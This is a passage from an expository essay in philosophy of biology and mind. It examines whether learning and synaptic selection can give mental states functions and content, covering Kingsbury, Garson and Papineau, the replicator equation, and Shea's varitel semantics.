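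On this account, a trait malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion that slows down during hard exercise isn't malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood. Dong and Piccinini regard their view as largely compatible with the organizational account, since maintaining oneself is much the same as surviving and developing.

The appeal to types explains how a stopped heart can still have a function, because other hearts pump. But this requires some way of classing the stopped heart with the others. If hearts are classed by descent, functions depend on history again, and Swampman's heart is not a heart. If they are classed by structure and behaviour, Swampman's heart qualifies, but a badly deformed human heart might not. Hundertmark also doubts that the approach avoids the charge of epiphenomenalism, since a part would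 have its function because of what other things do.

Dong and Piccinini are explaining biological functions, and their four goals are much more general than the content of a belief. The bird's pecking contributes to its survival whether C is about something red or something edible. A learning history can at least show that the bird kept pecking at red cubes and stopped pecking at grey balls. The pecking's present contribution to survival doesn't include that record, so a theorist who relies on that contribution alone must find the same distinctions in what the bird would do now.

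## Does learning meet the conditions for selection? (1997–2008)

On the selected-effects account, a bird's history of rewards gives its states functions only if learning is a kind of selection. Papineau relied on learning being selection in his account of learned beliefs, but did not say in any detail what makes a process selection or which kinds of learning qualify.

In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) defined selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and environmental interaction, in which the interaction makes some things replicate more than others. This definition makes the claim easier to test. They wanted it to cover evolution, the immune system and operant conditioning without being so general that it was empty.

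The immune system is a useful comparison because its selection takes place within one lifetime. Different cells make different antibodies, and when a virus arrives, the cells whose antibodies bind to it multiply. The table compares this with a pigeon that learns to peck a button for food.

| | Immune system | Pigeon |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Cells make different antibodies | The pigeon pecks the button, scratches the floor and turns around |
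| Environmental interaction | Some antibodies bind to the virus | Only pecking the button brings food |
| Replication | The cells that make those antibodies divide | The pigeon pecks the button more often |

The cycles also repeat in both cases, since each peck that brings food affects what the pigeon does next. Only the last condition is in doubt for learning. When a cell divides, the new cells clearly descend from the old one. The pigeon also pecks more than before, but it isn't obvious that the later pecks are copies of the earlier ones.

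### The replicator equation

One reason to take the comparison seriously is that a simple model of learning leads to the same equation as a standard model of evolution. In the learning model, which John Cross proposed in 1973, a learner chooses each action with a certain probability. Suppose that it chooses action *i* and receives a payoff *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The probabilities then change as follows, where α sets the speed of learning:

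*p*ᵢ rises by α · *u*ᵢ · (1 − *p*ᵢ)

every other *p*ⱼ falls by α · *u*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ

Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, derive the average effect of this rule. With α included, the reasoning is:

1. With probability *p*ᵢ, the learner chooses *i*, and *p*ᵢ rises by α*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).
2. With probability *p*ⱼ, it chooses some other action *j*, and *p*ᵢ falls by α*u*ⱼ*p*ᵢ.
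3. Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected change in *p*ᵢ of α[*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ*p*ᵢ], where the sum covers every action except *i*.
4. Every term contains *p*ᵢ, so we can take it outside the brackets. What remains inside is *u*ᵢ minus the average payoff of all the actions, ū.

The result is:

expected change in *p*ᵢ = α · *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − ū)

Biologists use an equation of this form, the *replicator equation*, to describe how the proportions of different types in a population change. If *x*ᵢ is the proportion of type *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fitness and *f̄* is the population's average fitness, then:

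rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Suppose the pigeon is equally likely to peck either of two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.8 and the right one 0.2, so the average reward is 0.5. If α is 0.1, a peck on the left raises the probability of pecking left from 0.5 to 0.54, and a peck on the right lowers it to 0.49. The average of these is 0.515, an increase of 0.015, which matches the formula, since 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.015.

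In a population of 1,000 pigeons that don't learn, half inherit a tendency to peck left and half a tendency to peck right. If the left-peckers increase by 8 per cent in a generation and the right-peckers by 2 per cent, there will be 540 left-peckers and 510 right-peckers, so 51.4 per cent will peck left. The small difference from the learning model's 51.5 per cent disappears as the steps get smaller. Börgers and Sarin proved in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) that, under certain conditions, the learning model approaches the replicator equation in this way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states the result for Cross's rule, but only for fixed, finite periods of any length.

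Learning under Cross's rule involves competition between alternatives, as natural selection does, so a behaviour can become less common even though it is always rewarded. Pecking the right button always brings the pigeon some grain, and each such peck slightly raises the probability of pecking right. But pecking right still becomes less common on average, because pecking left brings more grain. In the same way, a trait can benefit every animal that has it and still disappear because another trait is more beneficial.

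The equation doesn't show whether anything makes copies, though. *p*ᵢ is the probability that one pigeon will take a given action, whereas *x*ᵢ is a proportion of a population whose members have parents. Börgers and Sarin presented their theorem as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory.

The equation also describes processes in which there is plainly no copying. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) uses it to describe how someone revises probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose that Joan thinks the animal in her garden is equally likely to be a cat or a fox. She then hears a noise that a cat would make with a probability of 0.8 and a fox with a probability of 0.2. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it is a cat rises to

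(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation applies to two types of insect that start out equally common. If each insect of the first type leaves eight offspring before dying and each of the second type leaves two, the first type will make up 80 per cent of the next generation. But Joan's hypothesis about the cat, unlike the insects, has not reproduced.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare reproduction, imitation of people who are doing better, and learning by keeping a running score for each option. All three approach the replicator equation when their steps are small. With large steps, they behave differently even in a simple game where an option becomes less rewarding as more people choose it. Reproduction still leads to a stable balance between the options, imitation may or may not, depending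 on where the balance lies, and the scoring method almost always becomes chaotic. Their model of reproduction is also mathematically equivalent, at every step size, to a different learning algorithm. So even if a learner's behaviour matched the model of reproduction exactly, the match would not show that the behaviour has ancestors.

### What counts as a copy

In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury adopts a slightly modified version of the definition by Hull and colleagues. "Replication" suggests very accurate copying, and Kingsbury requires only that B be a copy or descendant of A in a looser sense. Even in that sense, three conditions must hold:

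1. B resembles A in some respects.
2. B exists because of A.
3. At least some of the resemblance depends on A, so that if A had been different in those respects, B would not have had the features they share.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Last week's food gave you the energy to get this week's, and may resemble it, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

The pigeon's early pecks plausibly meet all three conditions. A peck that brings food helps to cause later pecks, and if the pigeon had pecked with its beak open, the later pecks might have been open-beaked too. One could object that later pecks don't descend from earlier ones, because they all come from the same connection in the pigeon's brain. Your red blood cells, similarly, all come from the same bone marrow and don't descend from one another. Kingsbury replies that hearts belong to a lineage if anything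 does, even though they don't directly produce one another either, as your mother's heart didn't make yours.

The pigeon's pecking seems to fall between these cases. Copied genes link your mother's heart to yours, whereas two pecks may be linked only by a single neural connection that has lasted. But a peck that brings food strengthens the connection and so makes similar pecks more likely, while a red blood cell doesn't normally make the marrow produce more cells like itself. Kingsbury concludes that operant conditioning may well be selection, which seems fair given how loose the conditions are.

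Kingsbury requires copying in order to separate selection from mere *sorting*. Waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, so eventually most of the remaining rocks are hard. A rock's hardness helps explain why it is still there, but nobody would say that the rock is hard *in order to* survive the waves. According to Kingsbury, this is because rocks don't reproduce. If they did, and hard rocks had more offspring and passed on their hardness, the hardness of a present-day rock would have a function.

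### From pigeons to beliefs

Most human beliefs do not come from conditioning. Kingsbury considers trial and error the most promising alternative and describes a gardener who spends five years learning to grow good tomatoes:

1. The gardener plants two varieties in untreated soil. Hypothesis P is that variety A will thrive there, and hypothesis Q is that variety B will.
2. Variety A does better, though not well enough. The gardener drops Q and replaces P with two modified versions. P1 is that A will thrive if the soil is more acidic, and P2 is that it will thrive if the soil is less acidic.
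3. The plants in the less acidic soil do badly, so the gardener drops P2. Those in the more acidic soil improve, and P1 leads to P3, that A will thrive with more acid and added nutrients.
4. P3 passes several more trials and becomes a belief.

In this apparent family tree, successful hypotheses have offspring and unsuccessful ones do not, except that P3, the most successful, has none because the gardener stops modifying it. P3 succeeds by lasting, which is not enough on this definition. One could instead count each planting, or each time the gardener thinks of P3, as a descendant of the one before, but that raises the same question about a common cause as the pigeon's pecks did. Kingsbury allows that the process may be selection, but points out that the example has to be designed very carefully. A sensible gardener might have kept Q, for instance, since variety B could have done better once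 the soil was treated.

The example is also limited as an account of content, because the gardener could not have tested P1 without already having thoughts about acid, soil and tomatoes. The trials may explain why the gardener believes P3 and not P2, but both hypotheses had content before the trials began.

Many beliefs don't involve even this much trial and error. You may have learned that Paris is the capital of France by reading it in a book. Your brain probably discarded the typeface and the position of the sentence on the page, but you didn't try out the belief that Paris is the capital of Spain and find that it worked badly. You may never have considered the question before, and the belief may never have benefited you. Kingsbury suggests that people might simply find learning satisfying, which would be a kind of reward, but there would still have been no rival beliefs to select against.

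### Selected concepts and the can-opener

A defender of Papineau could say that learning selects concepts and that beliefs get their functions from the concepts in them. The belief about Paris would then not need its own trials. Kingsbury has two objections to this.

Concepts may not come from selection either. Babies start to put things into categories before they can speak or do much else, so it is hard to see what rewards them for choosing one set of categories over another. Kingsbury grants that they may benefit from subtle social behaviour, or enjoy dividing up their surroundings more finely, but still finds no copying. The cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in 1989 that babies are born with a large range of specific structures and that experience determines which of them develop. He called this selection, but it seems more like what happens to the rocks on the beach,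 because nothing multiplies.

The other objection, which would apply even if learning did select concepts, is that a belief doesn't acquire a function merely because the concepts in it have functions. A can-opener, for example, has a blade for cutting the lid, a cog for turning the blade and a handle for turning the cog. Suppose these parts came from other machines and fell together by accident. The parts still have their functions, and the whole will open cans if they perform them. But the whole doesn't have the function of opening cans, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it.

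This seems right about functions, but a theory of content may not need beliefs to have functions of their own, because the content of a belief does depend on the contents of its concepts. If the concept of a cat is about cats because of how someone learned it, the belief that there is a cat in the garden can be false even if the belief itself has no function. Kingsbury leaves this open as one of two options for teleosemantics. The other is Millikan's derived functions.

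If content is built from learned concepts, we still need to explain how the concepts combine. The thought that the cat chased the fox contains the same concepts as the thought that the fox chased the cat, so something else must make them different thoughts. The natural candidate is the mechanism that puts concepts together. If evolution gave that mechanism its function, the two options are less separate than they look. A belief would then be more like a can-opener from a factory that makes them than like the accidental can-opener.

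### New functions within an evolved one

On Millikan's option, learning may seem unable to confer functions of its own. Carolyn Price argued for something like this in *Functions in Mind* (2001), pointing out that animals can learn the wrong thing. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, illustrates the argument with two mice. Frederick eats a poisonous aconite leaf, falls ill and learns to avoid aconite. Natasha eats blackberries on a morning when acid rain has fallen on them, falls ill and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Both mice learned in the same way, but only Natasha learned the wrong thing. Something other than the learning itself must therefore explain the difference, namely the evolved function of helping mice to avoid poison.

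Artiga accepts this explanation of the mice and agrees that most learning isn't selection, but he thinks that a rat in a box with a light and a lever is different. Mice evolved a fairly specific rule, to avoid anything that smells like food that made them ill. Rats evolved no rule about lights and levers, and the most specific rule one can find is to do whatever gets reinforced. According to Artiga, following that rule amounts to acquiring new functions. The rat is supposed to press the lever because of its history of rewards, while evolution explains why it learns in this way at all. The rat can still learn the wrong thing, because its learning mechanism also has the function of increasing the rat's fitness, and a rewarded habit may not do that.

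If conditioning is selection, this shows that one habit can have both a direct function from learning and a derived function from evolution. But the generality of the rat's rule doesn't show that conditioning is selection. The chameleon's rule, to match whatever it is sitting on, is also general, and it gives a new skin pattern a function without selection among patterns. The rat differs from the chameleon because its own rewards favoured one action over others. Artiga counts repeating an action as replicating it, so his argument still depends on whether repetition is a kind of copying.

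### Is copying necessary?

The rocks are Kingsbury's main reason for thinking that functions require copying, but they differ from the pigeon in other ways as well. A better test would vary only whether copying occurs. Suppose that in one pigeon, each reward makes the connection behind the peck produce a slightly stronger copy of itself and then dissolve. In another, each reward strengthens the existing connection by the same amount. Both pigeons peck the same button, get the same food and stop pecking at the same time if the food runs out. In both, pecking is common now because it brought food in the past.

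It would be strange if pecking had the function of getting food in only the first pigeon. If someone disconnected the button, both pigeons would be failing in the same way, and the food, the button and the usefulness of the habit would be the same for both. This suggests that a connection might acquire a function just by being retained because of its effects, without being copied. But the hardness of a rock on the beach also persists because of its effects, so anyone who drops the copying requirement needs another way to explain why the hardness has no function.

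## Selection among synapses and functions from retention (1973–2019)

Brain development is a real case of retention without copying. Neurons form more connections than will last, and whether a connection survives depends partly on what it does. Neuroscientists described this as a kind of selection decades before Justin Garson argued that it gives the surviving connections functions.

### How the brain loses connections

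A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, whose branches end at synapses on other neurons or on muscles. In 1973 the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, with Philippe Courrège and Antoine Danchin, proposed a theory of how experience shapes these connections. Changeux (2012), in *Synaptic Epigenesis and the Evolution of Higher Brain Functions*, explains it roughly like this:

1. Molecules on the surfaces of cells guide a growing axon to the right kind of target, but they do not specify every synapse.
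2. The axon branches profusely and forms more synapses than will survive. These early synapses are *labile*, meaning that they can either become stable or disappear.
3. Signals pass through the network. Some come from neurons that fire spontaneously, and others come from the senses.
4. Depending on this activity, some synapses become stable and others degenerate.

The theory, called *selective stabilization*, was partly a response to the small number of human genes. People have about as many genes as mice, between 20,000 and 25,000, but a mouse has about 40 million neurons and a person has at least 50 billion. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, about half of an adult's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses form after birth, at about a million a second. At that rate, those formed after birth would take about sixteen years to form, which leaves plenty of time for experience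 to affect the result.

The theory also allows different wiring to produce the same behaviour. In one species of fish whose members can be genetically identical, the branching of particular motor neurons differs between individuals, and even between the left and right sides of one fish, yet the fish all swim the same way. If a connection's function depends on the effect that preserved it, two animals could have states with the same content but quite different physical vehicles.

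The best-known evidence that synapses compete comes from experiments that Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel published in 1963. Garson (2016) uses them as an example in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*. Most cells in a normal kitten's visual cortex respond to both eyes. If one eye is covered from birth, within a few months most of these cells respond only to the other eye, and they still do after the covered eye is uncovered.

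When a kitten is deprived of vision in one eye, activity from the open eye must help to eliminate the deprived eye's synapses. If disuse alone eliminated them, kittens deprived in both eyes would lose the synapses of both, but these kittens keep their cells that respond to either eye.

Several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre in a newborn rat, but two weeks later only one does. Changeux adds that the surplus connections remain if neural activity is blocked, so activity helps eliminate synapses as well as preserve them.

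Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's wiring comes from selection. Some critics, including Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, have put more weight on the growth of new connections. Garson replies that these critics describe selection as a single round of overproduction and pruning, while its defenders mean many rounds of growth and loss.

### Edelman's wider theory

Gerald Edelman, an American biologist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on antibodies, proposed a much more ambitious theory in 1978. Edelman (1993) argues in *Neural Darwinism* that selection acts mainly on *neuronal groups*, sets of hundreds to thousands of closely connected neurons. Development produces varied groups, and experience then strengthens the synapses of the groups whose responses help the animal. Signals running in both directions between groups, a process he calls *reentry*, coordinate different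 parts of the brain, so that an animal sees a ball's colour and movement together. Edelman wanted to explain how an animal comes to sort the world into categories without being given labels.

His team built a computer simulation, Darwin III, with a movable eye and a jointed arm. Whenever something strongly stimulated the centre of the eye, the program strengthened the synapses that had just been active. The eye eventually learned to follow moving objects without being programmed to. Without the part of the program that registered such successes, no consistent behaviour developed. So the selection depended on a standard of success, which the designers supplied and which evolution would have to supply in an animal.

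The evidence for Edelman's theory is weaker than the evidence for competition between synapses. He cited recordings from cats in which neighbouring neurons fired in synchrony while a bar moved across the animal's field of view. These recordings suggest that neurons work in groups, but not that the groups compete or that experience selects among them. Francis Crick and others criticised the theory in the late 1980s, and Edelman replied that they had misunderstood selection. In 2012 Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues objected that the process isn't really Darwinian, because neuronal groups don't reproduce.

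The theory has not become a standard account of how the brain works, but it still has some followers. In 2017, for example, *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning* used it to explain how people acquire skills. Selective stabilization is also still used. In *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network*, it helps a simulated network learn to recognise handwritten digits. Garson's argument needs only competition between synapses, so it doesn't depend on Edelman being right.

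### Garson's generalized theory

From 2011 onwards, Garson used these findings to revise the selected-effects account. On the *generalized selected-effects theory*, a trait's function is an activity that, within some population, helped to bring about either its differential reproduction or its differential retention. *Differential retention* means that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, without reproducing. Hearts have their function because of differential reproduction, as before. For a synapse in the kitten's visual cortex, the relevant parts of the definition apply like this:

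1. *An activity.* A synapse from the open eye passes that eye's signals to a cell in the cortex.
2. *That helped to bring about its differential retention.* This synapse survived, and one from the covered eye did not, because this one was passing on signals.
3. *Within a population.* The two synapses were competing for the same cell, so one survived at the other's expense.

The surviving synapse therefore has the function of passing on visual signals. If it later stops releasing neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries signals between neurons, it is malfunctioning.

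Garson mainly argues that people accept the selected-effects account because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents and explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction. Differential retention does all this too, so requiring copying, as Kingsbury does, would be arbitrary. This seems right, and it fits the example of the two pigeons, whose pecking seemed to have the same function whether or not their neural connections copied themselves.

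The kitten is a less useful example for a theory of content. Its synapse survived because it was active, and it might also have survived if an experimenter had stimulated it electrically. Garson can reply that light in fact kept it active. But the synapse would have survived whether or not seeing benefited the kitten, whereas a rat's habit of pressing a lever persists because pressing brings food. The outcome of the behaviour therefore provides a standard of success only in the rat's case.

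### Rocks on a beach

If something can acquire a function merely by lasting, the hardness of Kingsbury's rocks seems to have a function. Garson replied that the rocks don't form a population. How fast one rock wears away doesn't affect the others, whereas one synapse can survive at another's expense.

Requiring copying wouldn't exclude every such case. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that clones smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Smooth bearings become more common because they are smooth, but their smoothness doesn't seem to have a function. So the traditional selected-effects account also has to explain which kinds of selection produce functions.

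Neander suggested a harder case for Garson, a pile of rocks that rub together when waves hit them. The harder rocks wear down the softer ones, so the rocks now affect how long their neighbours last. Garson's first response was to measure what the philosopher John Matthewson calls *linkage*:

linkage = pairs that affect each other / all possible pairs

In a flat pyramid of ten rocks, with four in the bottom row, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the linkage is 0.4. Garson suggested that a population might need a linkage well above 0.5. When several synapses compete for one place on a muscle fibre, the linkage is close to 1.

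But the answer then depends on the size of the pile. In a similar pyramid of six rocks, 9 of the 15 pairs touch, which gives a linkage of 0.6. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, points out that in a pile of three rocks every rock can touch every other, so the linkage is 1. Brandon Conley imagined a machine that shakes a container of rocks so hard that they constantly collide.

By 2024 Garson had conceded that linkage does not solve the problem. Peter Schulte had proposed that one thing competes with another only if it harms the other by doing what helps itself. On this proposal, a hard rock that grinds down a soft one isn't competing with it, because the hard rock gains nothing and even wears down a little. Garson thinks the proposal is still too broad, because an animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the other animals but isn't thereby competing with them. In his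 revised theory, the members of a population must be of the same type and affect each other's prospects by using shared resources.

This excludes the pile and the shaking machine but may not exclude every collection of rocks. Suppose a beach has one sheltered hollow with room for a single pebble. Round pebbles roll into it more easily than flat ones, and the first to arrive escapes the waves and keeps the others out. The pebbles are of the same type, and one survives by occupying a place that another could have used. The revised theory seems to imply that the pebble's rolling has the function of getting it to shelter. Garson could deny that a pebble *uses* the hollow, but then he would need to explain how a synapse uses its place on a muscle fibre.

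Garson and Papineau had also suggested that selection among synapses can be *cumulative*. In zebrafish, a winning axon can grow new branches and compete again, so one success builds on another, whereas the waves sort the rocks only once. But Garson and Papineau are reluctant to make this a requirement. The dark wings of the peppered moth seem to have the function of camouflage, although their spread through polluted Manchester was a simple change, not a cumulative one. Garson and Papineau also think a neuron's synapse with a muscle fibre has a function, even though a neuron that wins one fibre usually doesn't go on to compete for others. They therefore can't exclude the pebble just because the waves sort it only once.

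A better distinction between the two cases is that the synapse does something for the animal, while the pebble does nothing for the beach. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* proposes limiting functions to "selection for service", which may help here. If service means benefiting a larger system, this limit rules out the pebble. But it might also rule out a smoker's nicotine-seeking connections, which are Garson and Papineau's main example of functions that come from retention rather than evolution.

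Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, would rather accept that rocks have functions, though uninteresting ones. He notes that biologists recognise selection between two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates with unlimited food, though neither strain affects the other. So selection doesn't seem to need the interactions that Garson requires. On Bourrat's view, functions come in degrees, and a rock's hardness has very little because selection without multiplication can't build complex traits. Garson objects that biologists don't think a rock that wears away is malfunctioning.

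A theory of content could still work if rocks had functions. Even if a rock's hardness had the function of resisting waves, it would carry no information about them, because it doesn't vary with the conditions around the rock. A synapse's activity does vary with what is in front of the animal.

Roloff also argues that functions from retention are marginal because they explain less. Natural selection can explain why a trait became common, whereas retention explains only why a particular thing and nearly all its properties have lasted. But this focus on particular things may be an advantage for explaining learned content. Dretske thought that what happened to a frog's ancestors couldn't explain why that frog's fibres make it snap. But the retention of a synapse does help explain why a particular rat is wired as it is.

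### New contents from neural selection

In their 2019 paper, Garson and Papineau illustrate how selection among synapses could produce a new representation with an imaginary rat:

1. The rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not.
2. One neuron responds to red things and another to blue things. Each has a synapse onto a third neuron, which makes the rat try to eat whatever is there.
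3. When the rat tries a red thing, it gets food. When it tries a blue thing, it gets nothing.
4. As a result, the synapse from the "red" neuron survives and the synapse from the "blue" neuron disappears.
5. The surviving synapse now has the function of causing feeding. Feeding succeeds only if there is something edible there, so this is what the synapse's activity represents.

The vehicle is the release of neurotransmitter at the surviving synapse. In more realistic cases, it could be the activity of a whole group of synapses or a burst of signals at a particular rate. Neander would say the content is *red* rather than *edible*, but Garson and Papineau think selection among synapses can provide content on either view.

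The example shows how a state could acquire content within the rat's life, but it's a poor example of new content. Rats have always eaten edible things, and red is not new either. Only the connection between this sight and eating is new. To explain how a state could be about traffic lights, Garson and Papineau would need a case in which success depended on traffic lights and not just on some older property that traffic lights share with other things. They set aside the problem of content indeterminacy, but whether learning produces new contents depends partly on how we solve it.

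They also suggest that evolution could later make a learned connection inborn. If a habit is useful in every generation, genes that make part of it easier to learn will tend to spread, and eventually none of it may need to be learned. The connection's content could then stay the same while the source of its function changed from learning to evolution.

### Does reward select synapses?

Garson and Papineau's neurobiological evidence comes mainly from research on dopamine. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains with electricity. Researchers later traced this effect to neurons that release dopamine. On a widely accepted theory, these neurons signal unexpected rewards rather than rewards as such, which fits Kamin's finding that animals learn little from an outcome they already predict. Wolfram Schultz and others proposed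 that the dopamine favours synapses active at the time over competing ones. These synapses probably run from the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation.

This makes the proposal plausible, but the separate evidence for reward and for elimination doesn't show that they work together as they do in the imaginary rat. In kittens' eyes and rats' muscles, the losing synapses clearly disappear, but neural activity rather than reward determines which ones lose. The dopamine research shows clearly that reward matters, and less clearly that one synapse gains at another's expense. Changeux wrote in 2012 that more work was needed to establish how much reward contributes to selecting synapses during development.

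The gap matters because Garson's theory requires competition. Under *Hebb's rule*, a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to activate another, even if no other connection weakens. Garson holds that this alone creates no new function. If dopamine sometimes strengthens one synapse without affecting competing synapses, then on his view that strengthening alone should not create a new function either.

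Garson and Papineau discuss a similar problem with classical conditioning. When a dog learns that a bell comes before food, the connection between the relevant neurons grows stronger because they fire together, regardless of what the connection then does. They hold that the new connection represents that food will follow the bell, but that its function is derived. The *Aplysia* experiments that seemed to support Dretske also involved classical conditioning, so they fit Millikan's account better than selection among synapses.

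If derived functions can explain classical conditioning, they might also explain operant conditioning, and selection among synapses would then be unnecessary to the explanation. Garson and Papineau reply that learning would still produce new contents, whichever account of its functions is right. They add that it would be arbitrary to say that selection among genes can create functions directly but selection among synapses cannot. The two accounts differ little in practice except in cases like addiction, where the two sources of function can conflict.

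Harriet Fagerberg objected in 2022 that the generalized theory allows such conflicts. Garson accepts them and points out that natural selection at different levels can also give one trait conflicting functions. This reply is reasonable for functions but harder to accept for content, because if both functions fix what a smoker's brain state represents, the state could be true and false at the same time.

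Rosa Cao questioned in 2012 whether a single synapse can represent anything outside the brain, arguing that the receiving cell has access only to nearby signals, such as the amount of neurotransmitter in the synapse. Garson and Papineau reply that content depends on what the resulting behaviour needs to succeed, which for feeding is food, and not on what the cell can detect. This is a good reply if content depends on the consumer, as Millikan thinks. But the reply seems to imply that every synapse between the rat's eye and its jaw represents food, including those that only help to move the jaw.

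### From synapses to concepts

Garson and Papineau think that selection might explain concepts as well as simple perceptual states. They draw on Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017), which describes *unitrackers*, mental mechanisms for recognising the same thing or kind of thing on different occasions. Each unitracker is paired with a mental term for what it tracks.

Suppose someone has a unitracker that responds to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that this stuff is sweet. Later he tries fibreglass and concludes that the same stuff is not sweet. Because his judgments contradict each other, he either discards the unitracker or divides it in two. Unitrackers that keep producing consistent judgments survive.

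This could help explain concepts that reward can't, such as the concept of a proton. Physicists can measure a proton's charge in several ways and revise their methods if the results disagree, so consistency could favour one way of identifying protons over another.

But the process can't be the source of all content. To notice the contradiction about candyfloss, a person already needs a concept of sweetness and a way to represent that something is not sweet. Consistency also wouldn't separate two substances that seemed alike in every way the person had tested. Garson and Papineau do not commit themselves to the details of Millikan's proposal, but they use it to challenge the view, which they find in Sterelny and Neander, that selection explains only basic perceptual representations and that concepts need a different kind of explanation.

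## Shea's account: evolution, learning and persistence as sources of function (2018 onwards)

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) lists several processes that can each give behaviour a function. Learning from feedback is one of them, whether or not it involves copying or competition, so Shea's theory doesn't depend on the argument Garson and Papineau used to defend learned functions, that learning is a kind of selection. Shea prefers a list to a general formula because Wright's analysis, which would cover all these processes, also implies that Boorse's leaking hose has a function.

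The theory is about states like those that guide a person's hand towards a cup without the person thinking about it. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which may need a different theory. So the account doesn't explain Joan's belief that there is a cat in the garden, but it is relevant to whether learning can determine the content of the states that neuroscientists study.

### Task functions

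One of Shea's examples is a mountain chickadee called Jayla, who returns to food she has hidden. She can find it from many starting points and in many conditions, which makes finding it a *robust* outcome. An outcome is robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A constantly shaking ball will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but this outcome isn't robust in Shea's sense, because the ball isn't responding to anything.

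Finding hidden food is also a *stabilized* outcome, which means that its past effects help to explain why Jayla produces it now. Shea recognises three ways in which this can happen, and all of them apply to her:

1. *Natural selection.* Ancestral chickadees that found their hidden food left more descendants, who inherited the tendency.
2. *Learning with feedback.* Jayla goes back to her hiding places partly because she has found food there before.
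3. *Persistence.* The food has kept Jayla alive, so she is still around to look for more.

Shea takes persistence from organizational theories of function but makes it historical, so functions based on persistence depend on what has kept the organism alive, not on what would keep it alive.

A *task function* is an outcome that is both robust and stabilized. Robust outcomes that somebody designed a system to produce also count, but Shea doesn't use design to explain where content originally comes from, because designers' thoughts already have content.

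Shea combines the two requirements because robustness and stabilization tend to occur together in nature, since a process that stabilizes an outcome can also make it robust. For example, people who put on goggles that shift everything they see 15 degrees to the left miss when they first reach for things. Over a series of trials, feedback changes their movements until they reach accurately again, so they produce the same outcome in a different way.

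### From functions to content

An inner state has content, on this theory, when its relation to the world helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. The relation can be a resemblance in structure, like that between a map and a town, but the simpler case is correlation. A state C carries information about a condition F if

P(F | C) ≠ P(F)

Shea's requirement is much weaker than Dretske's, which is that F be certain given C. A state can therefore represent something even if it is usually wrong, as long as its correlation with that thing was strong enough to explain the system's successes.

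Every state correlates with many things, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. The frog's fibres correlate with small dark things, but this explains how frogs got fed only if we add that small dark things were usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition. Shea calls information that explains success directly in this way *unmediated explanatory information*, and holds that it is the state's content.

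Shea's theory combines two kinds of relation with four sources of function (evolution, learning, persistence and design), which gives eight sets of conditions under which a state has content. He calls the theory *varitel semantics* to mark this variety, and doesn't claim that any single definition covers all eight.

### Learning to tell two kinds of picture apart

Shea describes an experiment in which a participant learns to press the F key for one picture and the J key for another, earning points to exchange later for money. He also discusses ALCOVE, a neural network model of how people sort things into categories. To combine the two, suppose there are eight pictures, *a*1 to *a*4 in category A and *b*1 to *b*4 in category B, and the participant's brain works roughly as the model does.

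1. On the first trial, *a*3 appears. States in her visual system respond to its size and brightness, but nothing yet connects them with one key more than the other. She guesses, presses F and earns a point.
2. Over many trials, the connections that lead to the wrong key change, and those that lead to the right one remain. A set of intermediate states forms, each of which responds mainly to one picture. The states for *a*1 to *a*4 all come to activate an output state that makes her press F.
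3. She now presses F for any of the A pictures, even if the screen is a little dim or her hand has moved. This outcome is robust, and past points explain why she produces it, so it has become a task function.
4. Her early visual states represent features such as brightness, and each intermediate state represents a particular picture. The output state represents that the picture is an A, and it also directs her to press F. Together, these correlations explain how she gets the answers right.
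5. A week later the screen flickers, and *b*2 activates the state for *a*3. She presses F and earns nothing. The intermediate state has misrepresented *b*2 as *a*3, and this error explains her failure.

She might also mistake *a*1 for *a*3. She would then press the right key and get her point, but on Shea's account the intermediate state would still be wrong. So the theory doesn't simply equate being correct with being rewarded.

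It is harder to show that the intermediate state represents *a*3 and not just an A picture. Shea's rough test is to ask which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger. Suppose that when the state for *a*3 is active, the chance that *a*3 is on the screen is 80 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of another A picture and a 10 per cent chance of a B picture. She then presses the right key 90 per cent of the time. She would always be right if the state occurred only with *a*3, but also if it occurred with any A picture and never with a B picture. The test therefore doesn't settle which of the two contents is right. Shea chooses *a*3 because otherwise the intermediate and output states would represent the same thing, and the explanation would leave out a step in how she does the task.

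### Learned and evolved content

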